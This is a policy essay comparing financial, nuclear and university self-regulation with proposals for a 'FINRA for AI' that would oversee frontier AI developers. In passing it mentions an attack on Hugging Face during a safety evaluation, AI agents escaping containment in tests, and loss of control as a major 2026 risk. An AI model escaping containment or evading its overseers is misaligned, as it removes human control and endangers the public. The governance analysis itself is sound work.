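FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports several criticisms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors, but it labeled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, searched public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

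Self-regulators have missed bigger problems as well. Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud from inside a member firm. The 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal revealed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing that market at the time.

Both scandals led to reforms, including a whistleblower office and more public seats on governing boards. Thomas adds that the SEC has repeatedly judged the benefits of self-regulation to outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC has a stake in that judgment, because it would have to do much of FINRA's work if it decided otherwise.

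### The courts and the shotgun

Other critics think FINRA has too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier Examiner article that called for abolishing such bodies, describing them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

Challengers argue that Congress can't give a private body coercive power unless public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary, but it matters because an expelled firm may go out of business before it wins an appeal. A comparable body for horse racing has faced similar lawsuits.

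The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees this history as a warning for AI. When Congress set up the system in 1934, the SEC was supposed to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, an early chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. But exchanges did not police themselves as well as the public needed, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

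Cato concludes that under loose government supervision, an AI version would be a private body that could keep a company's product off the market with little accountability. Close supervision would make the body slow, and speed was the main reason for having it.

### The proposals for AI

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, in June 2026. Demis Hassabis made a similar proposal in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, but he runs Google DeepMind, so the two proposals aren't independent. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published later that month, is the most detailed of the three.

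| | Hassabis | Google | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models pass benchmarks that the body sets | Developers with a model above 10^26 computing operations, until a capability test is ready | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 operations; foreign ones must comply but can't vote |
| Supervising agency | A federal agency, not named | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | A new agency in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI |
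| Before release | Voluntary review up to 30 days ahead; later, models would have to pass | The developer declares that it followed its own framework and tested properly | Models must pass safety tests, even for internal use |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | The industry | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy |

Google's version would require the least of developers. Before a release, the body would rely solely on the company's statement that it had followed its own framework. Auditors would check this once a year using a predefined set of documents, such as the reports developers already publish with their models, and send their findings to the FARO in confidence. Nobody would have to judge whether the framework was adequate, although Google wants audits to cover substance once good standards exist.

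Hassabis wants actual testing, but "up to 30 days" could mean one day. Kahn describes it as at least 30 days, a much stronger promise. Even 30 days could be too short for a level 1 audit, the most limited kind. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Kahn's readers that the plan also needs a precise timetable for becoming compulsory and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

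Thomas is right to include internal use. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a safety evaluation, so a rule requiring evaluations would also have to specify how to contain the model during them.

The idea quickly gained support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Senator Dave McCormick backs it too, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for a body under the SEC. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something tougher, a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

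Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports, but that now looks very unlikely. On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are therefore due at the start of February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, is a former SEC chairman and has pointed to the SEC's and Federal Reserve's approaches to managing risk, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes. He may therefore be sympathetic to a FINRA for AI, but he hasn't committed to one.

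### One body or several?

Thomas's two articles illustrate Cato's dilemma. In April he wanted minor changes, such as updated tests, to take effect immediately. By July he had concluded that the supervising agency must approve every new rule. Hassabis would like to update the tests about every three months. If the agency took three months to approve each update, the tests in force would always be one version behind. A law could reduce the delay by giving the agency, say, two weeks to decide on routine changes.

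Cato would instead split the work among several specialised private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. CAISI would decide which models to cover and set a minimum standard for the tests. Private bodies could design tests and carry out audits, but a federal agency would have to either make any decision to punish a developer or stop a release itself, or promptly review the private body's decision.

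Leaving punishment to public officials is sensible and would make lawsuits like Alpine's less likely to succeed. The split by subject is less convincing. A single general-purpose model can pose both cyber and biological risks, so its developer might face several bodies with different demands. No agency is an obvious choice to supervise tests for loss of control, the risk that caused most of the trouble in 2026. Cato would also let bodies compete, which would tempt them to be lenient, as with the FRONTIER Act's competing verifiers.

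### Capture and newcomers

A FINRA for AI might have a dozen members instead of 3,000. Thomas argues that the supervising agency could then watch each one closely, and nobody could go unnoticed among thousands of others, as Madoff did. But each member would be far more powerful than a typical brokerage, and the body would depend on its members for expertise.

Thomas's main protection against capture is a board with two or three more independent members than industry members. The agency could also enforce the rules directly, and write a rule itself if the body failed to. He expects developers to want their rivals inspected, so the body would have some developers' support whenever it investigated another.

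Two details undermine this. Most of the industry members would have to approve any new independent member, so developers could keep out anyone with a reputation for being difficult. It would be safer to let the existing independent members choose their successors, subject to the agency's veto. The levy on computing power is supposed to stop any one developer from controlling the budget, but Google and Microsoft both develop AI and sell computing power, so they would pay a large share of the levy.

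Many campaigners oppose giving the industry this role at all. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that industry bodies can have a narrow role but should not replace public oversight.

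The best reply is that a government regulator can be captured too, by politicians. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, whereas only the board could remove members of his proposed body. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. But the agency overseeing Thomas's proposed body would still answer to the president, and the PCAOB's formal separation from the government didn't stop the SEC from replacing most of its board.

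Established developers might also write rules that keep newcomers out. Thomas considers this a small risk because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. If complying cost $20 million, it would add 2% to a $1 billion training budget. But training gets cheaper over time, and the same $20 million would add 40% to the budget of a company that could reach the threshold with $50 million. Thomas would at least have the agency, rather than the members, decide who is covered, and let newcomers object to a rule before it takes effect. Hassabis would let the body itself define a frontier model, which is riskier.

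### Do AI developers share a fate?

Ellis subtitled his talk on INPO "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Utilities mostly served their own regions, so they had little reason to compete for customers. They also used nearly identical technology and had few secrets from each other, so a utility could let an engineer from another company walk around its control room. OpenAI, by contrast, would be foolish to let an Anthropic engineer read its training code. FINRA's method of using its own staff as inspectors would suit AI better.

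Shared fate is harder to judge. Suppose a safeguard would delay a launch, cost the developer $500 million in profit, and cut the chance of a major accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident would cost the developer $20 billion, the safeguard is worth only $200 million to the developer, which therefore launches without it. If the accident would also cost each of four rivals $20 billion, the safeguard is worth $1 billion to the five companies together, and the rivals have a strong reason to insist on it. But if customers would move to the rivals after an accident, the rivals have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard.

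AI developers show some signs of shared fate. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all supported slower development in September. AI-related shares then fell around the world, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Investors evidently thought a slowdown would hurt the whole industry, but the fall doesn't show how they would react to an accident at one company. Thomas describes a closer parallel from earlier in the year, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model and the White House soon put similar pressure on OpenAI. But the government lifted both restrictions after informal talks.

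The evidence on the other side is stronger. When Anthropic weakened its safety commitments early in 2026, it said that promises it made alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI complained that its 11-day pause in September had put it at a disadvantage. The attack on Hugging Face didn't lead the government to shut down other developers, and Trump dismissed the executives' calls for restraint. An AI executive in late 2026 therefore had much less reason than a utility boss in 1979 to fear that a rival's accident would close his own company. American users could also switch to Chinese models if American developers had to stop, whereas Pennsylvanians couldn't have switched to electricity from foreign reactors.

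Some people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, a fate all developers would share. But a developer that expects its rivals to carry on regardless may decide that stopping would only put someone less careful in the lead.

Developers' shared interest in avoiding accidents is therefore real but probably too weak to hold a voluntary body together. A body for AI would need compulsory membership from the start, and a public regulator willing to act when the body doesn't. It could still hold closed meetings like INPO's, where chief executives would see the companies ranked by how often their agents had escaped containment in independent tests. Because AI companies compete so hard, their executives might hate coming last even more than the utility executives did.

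## Universities: self-governing institutions under national standards

Universities have much more freedom than brokerages, which are all subject to the same FINRA rulebook. They decide what to teach, how to test it and who deserves a degree, while outsiders mainly check whether they make those decisions competently. AI developers who want to judge their own models could cite universities as a precedent. Australia combines this freedom with binding national standards, and the United States has the best evidence of what happens when the outside checks are weak.

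### Australia's standards and its regulator

Australia's education minister issues minimum standards for higher education, called the Threshold Standards, under a 2011 Act. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Higher Education Standards Framework (Threshold Standards) 2021* (2021), universities and colleges must meet these standards to register, and stay registered, with the national regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA). Curtin University lists the seven areas the standards cover, which include teaching, research, governance and the university's own quality assurance.

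Open Legal Blog Archive's *The Education Department’s ‘Modernising and Strengthening TEQSA’s* (2025) describes the standards as principles-based, so that very different institutions can meet them in their own ways. Each university must set out what its students should be able to do by the end of a course, check whether they can, and compare their results with those on similar courses elsewhere. The standards don't list what students in a particular subject, such as chemistry, have to know.

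Most colleges need TEQSA to accredit a new course before they can offer it. Accreditation here means deciding that a particular course meets the standards. Universities have "self-accrediting authority" and make this decision themselves. According to TEQSA's *Application guide for self-accrediting authority* (2025), other registered providers can apply for this authority at any time, or ask TEQSA to widen the authority they already have. TEQSA can also attach conditions to the authority.

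This is a form of earned autonomy, in which an institution gets more freedom to judge its own work after showing that it can do so well. Australian universities are still reviewed at least every seven years, when they have to renew their registration.

### A medical degree from design to graduation

Suppose Karri, an imaginary university in Perth, wants to offer a medical degree. The process would go roughly like this:

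1. Karri's medical faculty designs the degree, and its academic board, a committee of senior academics, decides whether to approve it. The Threshold Standards require scrutiny by competent people who are independent of the staff designing and teaching the course. TEQSA doesn't have to approve anything at this stage.
2. The Australian Medical Council (AMC), an independent professional body, sends a team to assess the degree, including the training that students will get in hospitals. If the AMC accredits it, the Medical Board of Australia can accept it as a qualification for new doctors.
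3. Once students have started, Karri monitors how many drop out or fail, and compares the figures with those at other medical schools. It also reviews the whole degree at least every seven years. The AMC asks for regular reports and later reassesses the degree.
4. When Karri's registration is due for renewal, TEQSA examines the university as a whole. It might look at the medical degree as a sample, but it mainly wants to know whether Karri's own approvals and reviews find problems and fix them.
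5. Graduates work under supervision as interns for a year before the Medical Board grants them general registration.

Most degrees skip the second and fifth steps. Outside checks are strictest where an incompetent graduate could kill someone. A history degree can go from Karri's academic board to its first students without any outside body approving it. Engineering falls in between. Engineers Australia, the profession's main body, accredits engineering degrees, but many engineering jobs don't require an accredited degree.

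The professional body and the regulator also see different evidence. Suppose Karri admits 40 more medical students than its partner hospitals can train. Karri's policies and committee minutes might look fine to TEQSA, but an AMC team visiting the hospitals would hear about the crowding from the doctors there. The AMC could then attach conditions to the degree's accreditation or, in the worst case, withdraw it.

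Withdrawal of accreditation would be a severe penalty, because new graduates could no longer become doctors in the usual way. But Karri could go on teaching history and chemistry, so the AMC would have less reason to hesitate than a regulator that had to close the whole university. The two layers also support each other. If graduates need an accredited degree to practise, the Threshold Standards require the university to keep that accreditation, so a university that lost it would also be in breach of the standards TEQSA enforces.

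Universities and colleges complain about the duplication. IHEA (2025), which represents independent colleges and universities, wants TEQSA to coordinate with professional bodies and cut unnecessary reporting. Sharing routine figures would save time. But if either the AMC or TEQSA also relied on the other's visits, both would start to miss the same problems.

### What TEQSA has found

TEQSA sometimes criticises universities. MinterEllison's *TEQSA renewal of registration* reports that between April 2018 and June 2021, the regulator gave two universities a shortened registration and renewed four others for seven years with conditions. The conditions concerned governance, academic risk management, research, policies and reporting on student performance. Only one of these universities had since renewed its registration for the full seven years without conditions.

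These decisions are evidence that TEQSA considers more than a university's reputation, but they are not evidence that students learned more as a result. TEQSA's reviews were also slow, taking a year or more for renewal applications from 2022 and 2023, but they have since become much faster.

In 2025 the Australian government consulted on giving TEQSA stronger powers. It asked, among other things, whether universities should have a "positive duty" to comply with the standards (question reproduced in Regional Universities Network, 2025). Such a duty would give universities more responsibility for preventing breaches, instead of relying on TEQSA to find them.

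The Group of Eight (Go8), which represents leading research universities, accepted that TEQSA needs effective enforcement tools but thought a positive duty would be risky without a clear scope. It also asked for lighter regulation of "low-risk, high-performing institutions". Its members would benefit, but the request makes some sense because TEQSA has limited staff and well-run universities are usually low-risk.

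The same argument would be dangerous in AI. The developer with the best safety team may also have the most capable model, and so be high-risk despite performing well. A regulator that relaxed its checks on the best-run companies could scrutinize the most dangerous models least.

### Europe reviews the reviewers

Education ministers from across Europe adopted common quality standards in 2005 and revised them in 2015. The standards have three parts, one for each layer:

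- **Internal review:** Universities approve their own degrees, monitor them and use the results to improve them.
- **External review:** An outside agency considers the university's assessment of itself, sends a panel to visit, and follows up on the findings. The panel must include at least one student.
- **Review of the agencies:** An outside panel reviews each agency at least every five years, including its independence and methods.

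Europe's agencies have to publish their panels' reports in full, while an Illinois developer redacts its own audit before publishing it. AI audit reports would need some redactions to keep dangerous details private, but Europe's rule is a better starting point because whoever wants to remove something has to justify it.

The third part resembles the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms, but is weaker. The panels that review agencies often include people from other agencies, who might be lenient in the hope of similar treatment later. Europe's standards also leave enforcement to each country, so an agency that does badly can keep its role at home even if it loses standing abroad.

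### The gate to American student aid

American colleges don't have a national minimum standard like Australia's, but their students can't get federal grants and loans unless the college has approval from an accreditor that the Department of Education recognises. This works somewhat like deemed status for hospitals, except that Congress forbids the department to prescribe the content of accreditors' standards, for example on student achievement.

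Accreditors are mostly non-profits funded by colleges' membership dues. Every few years, and at least once a decade, a college writes a self-evaluation. Volunteers, generally from other colleges, then visit and write a confidential report. A board that includes people from member colleges decides whether to accredit the college. Center for American Progress (2016) points out that approval from any one recognised accreditor is enough to meet the accreditation requirement for federal student aid.

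*Higher Education* (2014), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor, examined the sanctions that accreditors imposed on colleges from October 2009 to March 2014. Accreditors sanctioned about 8% of colleges in that period. They put 328 on probation and terminated the accreditation of 66, or about 15 a year. GAO then compared colleges with weak and strong student outcomes, such as graduation, dropout and loan default rates, to see which were more likely to be on probation or lose accreditation.

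| | More likely to sanction colleges with weak student outcomes? | More likely to sanction colleges with weak finances? |
|---|---|---|
| Regional accreditors (mostly public and non-profit colleges) | Yes | Yes |
| National accreditors (mostly for-profit colleges) | No | Yes |
| All accreditors together | No | Yes |

The results didn't change when GAO accounted for differences in students' income, race, age and part-time study. Accreditors told GAO that finances were easier to judge than academic quality because there were widely accepted measures for finances but few for academic quality.

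National accreditors often set numerical targets for their members' student outcomes, while regional accreditors usually let colleges define academic quality for themselves. Yet the regional accreditors' sanctions corresponded more closely to student outcomes. The two groups oversaw very different colleges, so this doesn't show that numerical targets are useless. But a target only helps if colleges report their figures honestly and the accreditor acts on them.

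### Corinthian and its accreditor

Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit company with about 100 campuses, shows how accreditation can go badly wrong. Accreditors wanted evidence that its graduates found jobs. In a 2014 lawsuit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, alleged that Corinthian counted a job as a career if it lasted one day with the promise of a second, and that it paid some employers to hire graduates temporarily.

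The Department of Education restricted Corinthian's access to student aid in June 2014 after the company failed to provide data on its job placement rates. Corinthian ran short of cash, sold many of its campuses, closed the rest in April 2015 and went bankrupt. It was still accredited when it closed. In 2022 the department cancelled $5.8 billion in loans for about 560,000 former students, so taxpayers bore much of the cost.

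The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited many Corinthian campuses. The department stopped recognising ACICS in December 2016, restored recognition in 2018 under a new administration, and withdrew it for good in August 2022, more than seven years after Corinthian collapsed.

Part of the difficulty was that hundreds of colleges depended on ACICS, and their students would lose federal aid if the colleges couldn't find a new accreditor in time. The Under Secretary could face the same problem under the FRONTIER Act. If one IVO assessed three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would leave all three without an assessor. A law could prepare for this by naming a backup assessor for each developer.

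GAO also criticised the department for making little use of accreditors' sanctions when deciding which colleges or accreditors to examine. By fall 2015, the department had added the sanctions to its yearly risk assessment of colleges. But GAO did not record until August 2023 that staff were using a database of accreditors' decisions to choose which colleges to examine when an accreditor applied for renewal.

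### What the sanctions don't show

Accreditors have a reasonable defence against GAO's findings. They can refuse to accredit a bad college in the first place, and a refusal wouldn't appear among the sanctions. They may also help a weak college improve its teaching instead of putting it on probation. Official graduation rates could also be misleading, because at the time they left out part-time and returning students, who make up a large share of community college students.

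An accreditor that kept bad colleges out and improved the rest might therefore issue few sanctions, but so might one that did nothing. To tell them apart, the department could follow similar colleges before and after a review to see whether graduation rates or loan repayment improved. An AI assessor that claims to work better through quiet advice should likewise record what it recommended and what changed.

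Accreditors also argue that their independence protects academic freedom. Government inspectors who judged how well a university taught history might soon start deciding which history it could teach. A review by other academics is less likely to serve a politician's purposes.

It is unclear how well accreditors protect academic freedom and free speech in practice. FIRE, which campaigns for free expression, says in *The good, the bad, and the vague* that most accreditors have voluntarily adopted standards on one or the other. It has reported several colleges for breaking those standards, and says accreditors usually rejected or ignored its complaints. The standards may still deter some colleges, but they offer weak protection if accreditors won't enforce them.

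### Accreditation becomes a political weapon

President Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" against the "radical left" in a 2023 campaign video. His administration has since made it easier to start an accreditor and to leave one. In May 2025 it ended a detailed review of colleges that wanted to switch, as Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Department of Education Relaxes Accreditation Change Rules, Raising Quality Concerns* reports. At the end of October 2026 it issued a much broader rule, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026) describes the main changes:

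- A new accreditor no longer needs two years' experience before it applies for recognition. It needs standards, procedures and at least one applicant, and must have accredited someone before the department recognises it.
- Colleges can switch accreditors without waiting for the department's approval, unless they are trying to escape enforcement or get aid improperly. They must announce a switch on their website within 10 business days.
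- Accreditors have to consider student achievement in individual programmes as well as across the college, using measures such as completion rates, exam results and earnings. They still set their own pass marks.
- Accreditors must be more independent of related trade associations. For example, they can't share staff or, from July 2028, an office building with one.

A separate provision requires accreditors to consider a college's policies on intellectual diversity. The department says it isn't forcing accreditors to adopt any particular standard and can't police speech. Bob Shireman, an education official under President Obama, thinks the rule would let it police speech indirectly by pressuring accreditors, according to WVPE's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026). Beth Akers of the conservative American Enterprise Institute supports much of the overhaul but is also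 uncomfortable with this provision.

The dispute is partly about how the department will use its powers, which nobody can know yet. But accreditors now have a reason to guess what officials want, because those officials decide whether to renew their recognition. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Secret Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July* reports that in June 2025 the department formally told Columbia University's accreditor that the university had broken civil rights law. The accreditor still had to make its own decision, but it could hardly have doubted that the department wanted it to act.

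An AI law could reduce this danger by limiting licensed assessors to reviewing defined severe risks. An official who disliked a chatbot's political answers could not then lawfully use an assessor's licence to raise them.

The argument over competition among accreditors is closer to the one about IVOs. In *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*, Blake (2026) reports that Nicholas Kent, the department's top higher education official, says accreditors have acted as a "cartel" that protects its own interests. Akers hopes that colleges will be freer to try new ways of teaching. Shireman expects colleges to switch accreditors as soon as theirs starts finding problems. Florida has gone further and led the creation of a new accreditor, which university systems in five other states also plan to use. A developer that helped found its own IVO would have even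 more influence over it, because there are so few developers.

The case for competition among assessors is weaker in AI than in higher education, because experimenting with safeguards against biological weapons is much more dangerous than experimenting with lecture lengths. If developers may switch assessors at all, they should have to disclose the switch promptly, as colleges do. They should also have to give the new assessor every report by the previous one, including drafts, and let the two talk.

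The department has also become tougher on some accreditors. On 21 October 2026 it barred two that oversee career colleges from accepting new institutions for a year, after finding that one had breached 21 criteria and the other 17. Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026) notes that existing members keep their accreditation and access to federal aid, which avoids the problem that made ACICS so hard to remove. The penalty has some effect because one of the two had roughly 300 applications pending. It would have little effect on an IVO whose clients already included most of the industry.

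The government has also started to judge some outcomes itself. Under another 2026 rule, undergraduate programmes have to show that their graduates earn more than the typical person with only a high school diploma, which the U.S. Department of Education calls a "modest" return on students' investment. A programme that fails in two years out of three loses access to federal loans, even if its accreditor approves of it. Earnings are a crude measure of education, and the test could penalise courses that lead to useful but badly paid work, but a college can't pass it by writing a better self-evaluation. There is no similarly simple measure for catastrophic AI risk.

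### How AI developers differ from universities

| | Universities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Why outsiders let them judge themselves | Academic freedom | Technical expertise and trade secrets |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly students and taxpayers | Possibly millions of people who never used the model |
| How fast failure spreads | Over years, one intake of students at a time | Within days, sometimes irreversibly |
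| How many there are | Thousands in the United States | Five to ten in the United States |
| Disinterested peers | Plentiful at other universities | Scarce; many of the best experts work for the developer or a rival |
| How quickly practice changes | Over several years | Over weeks or months |
| Most credible sanction | Conditions, or loss of accreditation for one degree | Suspension of one model or use, where the law allows it |

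The first difference matters most for deciding how much freedom a developer should have. Academic freedom is a reason for governments to stay out of a university's teaching even if they have the expertise to judge it. The reasons for letting a developer judge its own models are practical, and they would become much weaker if a government hired enough good engineers and could keep trade secrets safe. A developer's autonomy, unlike a university's, should therefore shrink as outside expertise grows.

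A bad history degree mainly harms people who chose to study for it. They may have been poorly informed, as Corinthian's students were, but better information could have helped them. People who die in a biological attack can't protect themselves by reading the developer's safety reports. The closest comparison is a medical degree, since patients don't choose where their doctor trained. For medical degrees, Australia adds a professional accreditor and a year of supervised work, and an AI model with dangerous skills deserves at least as much caution.

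Speed matters more in overseeing AI developers than in overseeing universities, because universities have time to correct mistakes. If Karri's first medical students do badly in their third year, the university can improve their training before they treat patients alone. A developer may not get the chance to correct its mistake if its model escapes or someone steals the weights. Regulators also can't simply copy the Australian timetable, because AI models change far too much in seven years.

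With only ten companies to oversee, an AI regulator could easily station a team permanently at each one, which TEQSA can't do at every institution it registers. But having so few developers also makes peer review much harder, because they are direct competitors with secrets to protect. An academic from Sydney who reviews Karri's chemistry degree, by contrast, gains little from being unfair and has probably competed with its chemists only for grants, if at all.

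Independent academics, government institutes and non-profits could replace those peers, as could former employees who had sold their shares and completed a long enough waiting period. There are too few of these people for an AI scheme to rely on volunteers, as American accreditors do, so it would have to pay them for their time.

Severe sanctions are hard to use in both higher education and AI. An accreditor that closes a college faces anger from students and the town, and a regulator that switched off a widely used model might disrupt hospitals and businesses. American accreditors can require a college to plan how its students will finish their studies if it closes. Developers could similarly plan how to move customers to an older, safer model, which would make a threat to suspend the new one more credible.

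### Which parts carry over

Earned autonomy would suit minor updates to AI models. Outside reviewers could begin by checking every decision Tallow made about whether an update was safe to release. If its judgement proved reliable, Tallow could approve certain kinds of update itself, and the reviewers would recheck a random sample. Tallow would lose this authority automatically if it hid an incident or its model gained a dangerous new capability.

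Tallow would need a long record to earn this. If assessors rechecked 50 randomly chosen decisions, a developer that got 6% of its decisions seriously wrong would have about a 5% chance of showing no serious mistakes (0.94⁵⁰). A developer with a 1% error rate would have about the same chance over 300 decisions (0.99³⁰⁰). A good record on minor updates would also be weak evidence of how Tallow would handle its first model capable of helping to make a biological weapon, so such a model should go to outside assessors however good Tallow's record is.

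Periodic external review would also suit AI developers if it happened often enough. A yearly review could examine Tallow's whole system of internal checks, as TEQSA does with a university. Extra reviews could follow serious incidents or large jumps in capability. Between reviews, Tallow could copy the academic board by requiring approval from competent staff who hadn't worked on the model.

A further layer of oversight could be modelled on the AMC. A specialist body for biological risk could decide whether Tallow's tests and safeguards in that field were good enough, and another could do the same for cybersecurity. The regulator would still oversee the company as a whole. This resembles Cato's proposal to divide AI oversight by subject and would have the same problem, which is that no existing profession covers loss of control.

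Frontier AI developers shouldn't have a university's freedom to set its own goals. American law lets colleges define student success differently according to their missions, because a music school and a nursing school have different aims. The public has the same interest in preventing a catastrophe whichever company builds the model, so Tallow shouldn't be able to choose a lower safety standard because its mission differs from its rivals'.
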